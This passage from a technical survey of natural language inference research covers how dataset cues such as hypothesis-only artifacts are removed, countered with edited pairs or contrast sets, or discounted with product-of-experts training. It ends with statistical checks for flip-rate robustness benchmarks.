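The first objection is weaker for entailment than for most tasks, because a researcher can pair each hypothesis with premises for every label. The hypothesis alone then doesn't reveal the label, but a model can still learn how the premise and hypothesis relate. The second objection still partly holds, because a premise that contradicts "Experts were sentient" has to be very odd, and a model trained on many odd premises may stop using the ordinary knowledge that the definition of entailment allows.

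Adversarial filtering removes items that are too easy for a simple classifier, without requiring researchers to specify a cue. The best-known version is AFLite, which Le Bras and colleagues (2020) studied in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*.

1. Train a model on a small part of the data, set that part aside, and use the model to turn every remaining item into a list of numbers.
2. Split these items at random many times. Each time, train a simple classifier on one part and let it predict the labels of the other.
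3. Score each item by how often the classifiers got it right when they had not trained on it.
4. Remove the items with the highest scores and repeat.

A RoBERTa model's accuracy on SNLI fell from 92% to 62% after this filtering. The method causes part of that drop because it keeps the items that a similar model finds difficult. These items probably include mislabeled pairs.

The phrase filter that Liu and colleagues applied to SNLI's training pairs shows how far removal can go. They made it stricter by lowering the threshold at which a phrase counted as tied to one label. The table gives InferSent's accuracies in percent.

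| A phrase counts if one label has more than | Training data kept | All test items | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 84.5 | 97.2 | 58.9 |
| 80% of its uses | 67.4 | 82.9 | 90.4 | 60.0 |
| 70% | 43.8 | 80.9 | 86.4 | 61.5 |
| 60% | 19.8 | 76.9 | 79.8 | 58.0 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 66.9 | 64.6 | 56.0 |

The strictest filter narrowed the accuracy gap between easy and hard items from 38 points to 9, but it did so because the model got worse on the easy ones. Accuracy on hard items was also lower than with no filter. Some of the loss comes from having only 4% of the data, although a random subset of the same size still gave 76.4% accuracy overall.

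### Writing pairs that break the link between cue and label

Instead of removing items, researchers can add counterexamples. To build a contrast set, they slightly change existing test items so that the gold labels change too. A model that follows a cue present in both versions of an item must get at least one of them wrong. Aluguvelly cites the 2020 study that introduced contrast sets, in which accuracy dropped by 10 to 25%.

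Román Jaimes automated this for SNLI. A language model edited only the premises of pairs whose hypotheses contained a phrase tied to one label. The edits changed entailed pairs to contradictions, contradictions to entailed pairs, and neutral pairs to either. For example, one premise described two boys jumping on a trampoline. The edited version puts the trampoline inside, so "The boys are outside" changes from entailed to contradicted. An edited pair was kept only if all the language models acting as judges accepted it.

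He then trained ELECTRA-Small on 14,631 original pairs, their 14,631 edited versions and an equal number of ordinary SNLI pairs, redrawn in each round of training. The share of 468 test items for which the model labeled both the original and edited versions correctly rose from 63.5% to 81.0%. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero on this measure, but not on paraphrastic consistency. Accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs fell from 89.4% to 88.4%.

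The new pairs also contain cues. "Nobody is" now appears equally often with contradiction and entailment but never with neutral, so a hypothesis-only classifier could still be right on half of those pairs instead of a third. None of the edited pairs is neutral, so a model that can recognise an edited premise, perhaps because it describes something unusual, could rule out neutral and answer "entailed" whenever the hypothesis contains "nobody". This is a naturally occurring version of the two-part code that Feng and colleagues planted in SNLI. The same procedure produced the training and test pairs, so some of the 17.5-point gain may come from such cues.

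Adversarial writing, the method used to build ANLI, reduced hypothesis-only accuracy to 42–43%, compared with 54.3% on MNLI, but models still use the remaining cues. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* found that, in ANLI's second and third rounds, removing the premise lowered most models' scores by 8 to 14 points less on items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right.

To build WANLI (2022), researchers identified MNLI pairs on which a model kept changing its prediction during training, asked GPT-3 to write new pairs with the same kind of reasoning, and had crowd workers revise and label them. Models trained on WANLI's roughly 108,000 pairs were 11 points more accurate on HANS and 9 points more accurate on ANLI than models trained on MNLI, which is four times as large. These gains show better transfer to other datasets but do not rule out label-dependent cues in WANLI.

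### Training a model to discount cues

When the training data can't be changed, researchers can change the training objective. In a product of experts, they first train a weak model b on the cue alone, for example a hypothesis-only classifier. They then train the main model m on complete pairs, but multiply its probabilities by those of the weak model:

p(y | P, H) = m(y | P, H) × b(y | H) / Σ m(y′ | P, H) × b(y′ | H)

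P is the premise, H the hypothesis and y a label, and the sum runs over all labels y′. Training minimises −log p for the gold label. At test time, the weak model is dropped and m predicts the label alone.

Suppose the hypothesis contains "nobody", and the weak model gives contradiction a probability of 0.90 and the other two labels 0.05 each. The main model still gives each label a probability of one third.

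| Gold label | Probability of gold label, ordinary training | Loss | Probability of gold label, product of experts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Entailment | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.05 | 3.00 |

On the contradiction, the loss is already small, so the main model gets little training signal from "nobody". On the entailed pair, the loss nearly triples, and the main model can reduce it only by using the premise. Since the cue helps on ordinary test items, a model that has not learned it should lose some accuracy there.

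An older method has a similar aim. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, trained a model to increase

log p(y | P, H) − α × log p(y | H)

where α sets how heavily the hypothesis-only prediction counts against the model. They trained on SNLI and tested on twelve other sets. The method improved accuracy on nine of them, mostly by less than 2 points, and cost 1.1 points on SNLI on average. The largest gain was 6.5 points on SPR, but the resulting 59.0% is still below the 65.4% from always giving SPR's most common label.

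In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI in several ways and measured each model's reliance on word overlap and its flip rate. For the flip rate, he had the language model Qwen2.5-7B rewrite 3,000 MNLI pairs under 12 instructions, such as changing names or making the hypothesis wordier, and used a separate entailment model to reject rewrites that seemed to change the label. The figures are percentages averaged over three training runs.

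| Training | MNLI accuracy | HANS accuracy | HANS, not-entailed pairs only | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6 | 59.0 | 20.0 | 10.9 |
| Product of experts, weak model sees overlap features | 83.3 | 69.8 | 58.5 | 11.8 |
| Product of experts, weak model is a weak learner | 82.5 | 59.8 | 29.3 | 12.6 |
| Extra training on rewritten pairs, short | 84.6 | 59.4 | 20.1 | 8.8 |
| Extra training on rewritten pairs, long | 84.5 | 64.7 | 31.7 | 8.8 |

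Training BERT in a product of experts with overlap features nearly tripled its accuracy on the not-entailed HANS pairs, but lowered its MNLI accuracy by 1.3 points and raised its flip rate. Short extra training on rewritten pairs cut the flip rate by a fifth but did not change the model's reliance on overlap. Ranking the two models by flip rate alone would put the second above the first.

The overlap features came from prior knowledge of the shortcuts in HANS, so the gain shows that the method removes a known shortcut. The method also lowered accuracy on the entailed HANS pairs from about 98% to 81%. The extra training used the same 12 instructions as the flip test. When Alavi trained BERT on other kinds of rewrites, the flip rate was almost unchanged at 10.8%. A better flip rate may therefore hold only for the kinds of edit in the training data.

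*UNMASK* also used a product of experts, which raised BERT's HANS average by about 11 points, to 63.8%. A variant that also reweighted the training pairs gained 12.6 points. Both lowered MNLI accuracy by at most 1.2 points. RoBERTa started higher on HANS, at 74.5%, and gained 3.5 points from the basic version. Erasing the cues from the model's internal representations lowered BERT's MNLI accuracy much more, by about 15 points.

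A third result from 2026 is weaker than its title suggests. Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, reports that SNLI accuracy fell only from 89.3% to 89.1%, while agreement with a hypothesis-only classifier fell from 49.9% to 45.0%. The method gives less weight to every item on which the hypothesis-only classifier is confident, rather than using the product above. This includes the most useful counterexamples, where the classifier is confidently wrong. The paper gives the classifier's accuracy as both 57.7% and 45.8%. The first cannot be right for the classifier in the comparison, because a model with 89.1% accuracy would have to agree with it on at least 46.8% of items, more than the reported 45.0%.

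Removing one cue can also make a model worse where another cue misleads. Alavi explains this with a model that adds up evidence. Suppose the real inference contributes 2 points towards the right label, cue A contributes 3 and cue B contributes 2.5, and a misleading cue subtracts its points. On an item where only B misleads, the total is 2 + 3 − 2.5 = 2.5, and the model is right. After training removes A, the total is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the model is wrong. In one of his experiments, BERT's HANS score first fell from 59.0% to 56.6% after training against the kind of rewrite that had moved its predictions most. It rose to 62.3% only after training against several more kinds.

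### Checking a robustness benchmark

The checks below are written for PaRTE's format, in which each original has one or more reworded versions, but they apply to any edit meant to preserve the label.

Before scoring any model, people should read a random sample of the edits and count how many changed the correct label. If they find none in 50, the true share δ could still be as high as 5.8%. If a model changes its prediction on a share F of all edits, its flip rate on the edits that keep the correct label is between (F − δ) / (1 − δ) and F / (1 − δ). With F at 10% and δ at 5.8%, that range is 4.5% to 10.6%, and more than half of the flips could be correct changes of answer. The sample should include the edits that cause the most flips. In Alavi's experiments, making the hypothesis wordier and adding a negation were the rewrites most likely to change the label, and a search for edits that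 moved BERT's predictions selected the wordier hypotheses first in every run.

The next check is to score a hypothesis-only baseline on the hypotheses before and after the edit. One baseline should be trained on the tested model's training data and another on the benchmark itself, with each original example and its edited versions kept on the same side of every train-test split.

| Accuracy before the edit | Accuracy after the edit | How to read the flip rate |
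|---|---|---|
| Chance | Chance | No sign of a hypothesis cue, but word overlap is still untested |
| Above chance | About the same | The cue survived, and the flip rate may be too low |
| Above chance | Chance | The edit removed the cue, and some flips come from losing it |
| Chance | Above chance | The edit added a cue, and the edits need repair |

Testing for artifacts with more than one classifier is worth the effort. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) compares a new Hebrew entailment dataset, built from existing Hebrew data for other tasks, with the dataset HebNLI. A classifier based on word counts scored 0.407 on the new dataset's hypotheses and 0.470 on HebNLI's, a modest difference with a margin of error of 0.036. A classifier based on a multilingual language model scored 0.424 and 0.578. The word-count classifier had missed much of the label information in HebNLI's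 hypotheses. A premise-only classifier and a simple overlap rule can detect cues that neither of these hypothesis-only classifiers can.

Reports should then give flips as four counts, right to wrong and wrong to right for each gold label, with a 95% interval on each rate. Finding no difference between the labels is informative only if the interval is narrow, and on a set of PaRTE's size it isn't. The direction of the flips is often more informative than the rate. RoBERTa changed 90 answers on PaRTE, and if 55 or more of them had gone from "entailed" to "not-entailed", chance would be an unlikely explanation. An imbalance like that suggests that the edits lower word overlap or add something the model associates with not-entailed, in which case the flip rate measures a bias as well as instability. In a three-way task, evaluators should count flips before merging neutral and contradiction.

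A cue can affect flips even when the two labels have equal flip rates, so the fourth check is whether label and cue interact. In this invented example, the cue is a negation word.

| Gold label | Flip rate without the cue | Flip rate with the cue | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed | 10% of 400 | 20% of 100 | 12% |
| Not-entailed | 21% of 200 | 6% of 300 | 12% |

The interaction is the effect of the cue on one label minus its effect on the other:

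(6 − 21) − (20 − 10) = −25 points

The estimate's standard error is 5.3 points, so the interval runs from about −35 to −15. Here the model's predictions flip less often when the cue is present on not-entailed items and more often when it is present on entailed ones, so the fairest main result to report is the flip rate on items without the cue, split by label. More than half of the uncertainty comes from the 100 entailed items with a negation word. Only 2.2% of MNLI's entailed hypotheses contain one of the four words counted above. At that rate, a set of PaRTE's size would have about 12 such items, so researchers will usually have to write more.

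An interaction may also arise because the items with the cue differ in other ways. *UNMASK* addresses this by using a language model to edit out the cue while keeping the label, then measuring how far the tested model's probability for the label associated with the cue falls. The researchers checked 100 of these edits by hand and found that 94 had kept the label. Of ten cues found in MNLI, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. One combination, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, raised the odds of its label tenfold, but neither model relied on it, so it is no reason to distrust their scores.

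All of these intervals should come from resampling original items. The researcher draws with replacement as many originals as the benchmark has, includes every reworded version of each one drawn, and recomputes the score. After about 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores is the interval. A comparison of two models should use the same draws for both, and if the interval for the difference in their flip rates includes zero, the benchmark does not show which model has the lower rate. If this interval is much wider than one that treats every reworded pair as independent, a few originals are producing many of the flips and are worth reading by hand. Researchers who train their own models also need several training runs, since *UNMASK*'s HANS scores for BERT varied by about 4 points from run to run.

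A constant-answer baseline is easy to add. It never flips, so a low flip rate is not evidence of robustness if the tested model's accuracy, averaged over the two labels, is close to the baseline's 50%. When edits change only the premise, the hypothesis-only classifier never flips either, so the tested model should also be more accurate than that classifier.

The last check is to repeat the test on newly written items. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* recommends reporting results on text written after the models' training data, together with a hypothesis-only analysis. Its own new items were based on sentences that shared no 13-word sequence with the public training data of the OLMo models. If a model flips more often on new items without cues than on the old benchmark, the old score was probably too favourable. If the rates agree, neither memorised items nor the old dataset's cues are likely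 to explain the score. The comparison works only if the new items are about as hard as the old ones. Models were 93 to 100% accurate on the paper's new items, and at such accuracies a two-way flip rate cannot exceed 14%, even for a model that relies on cues whenever it can.
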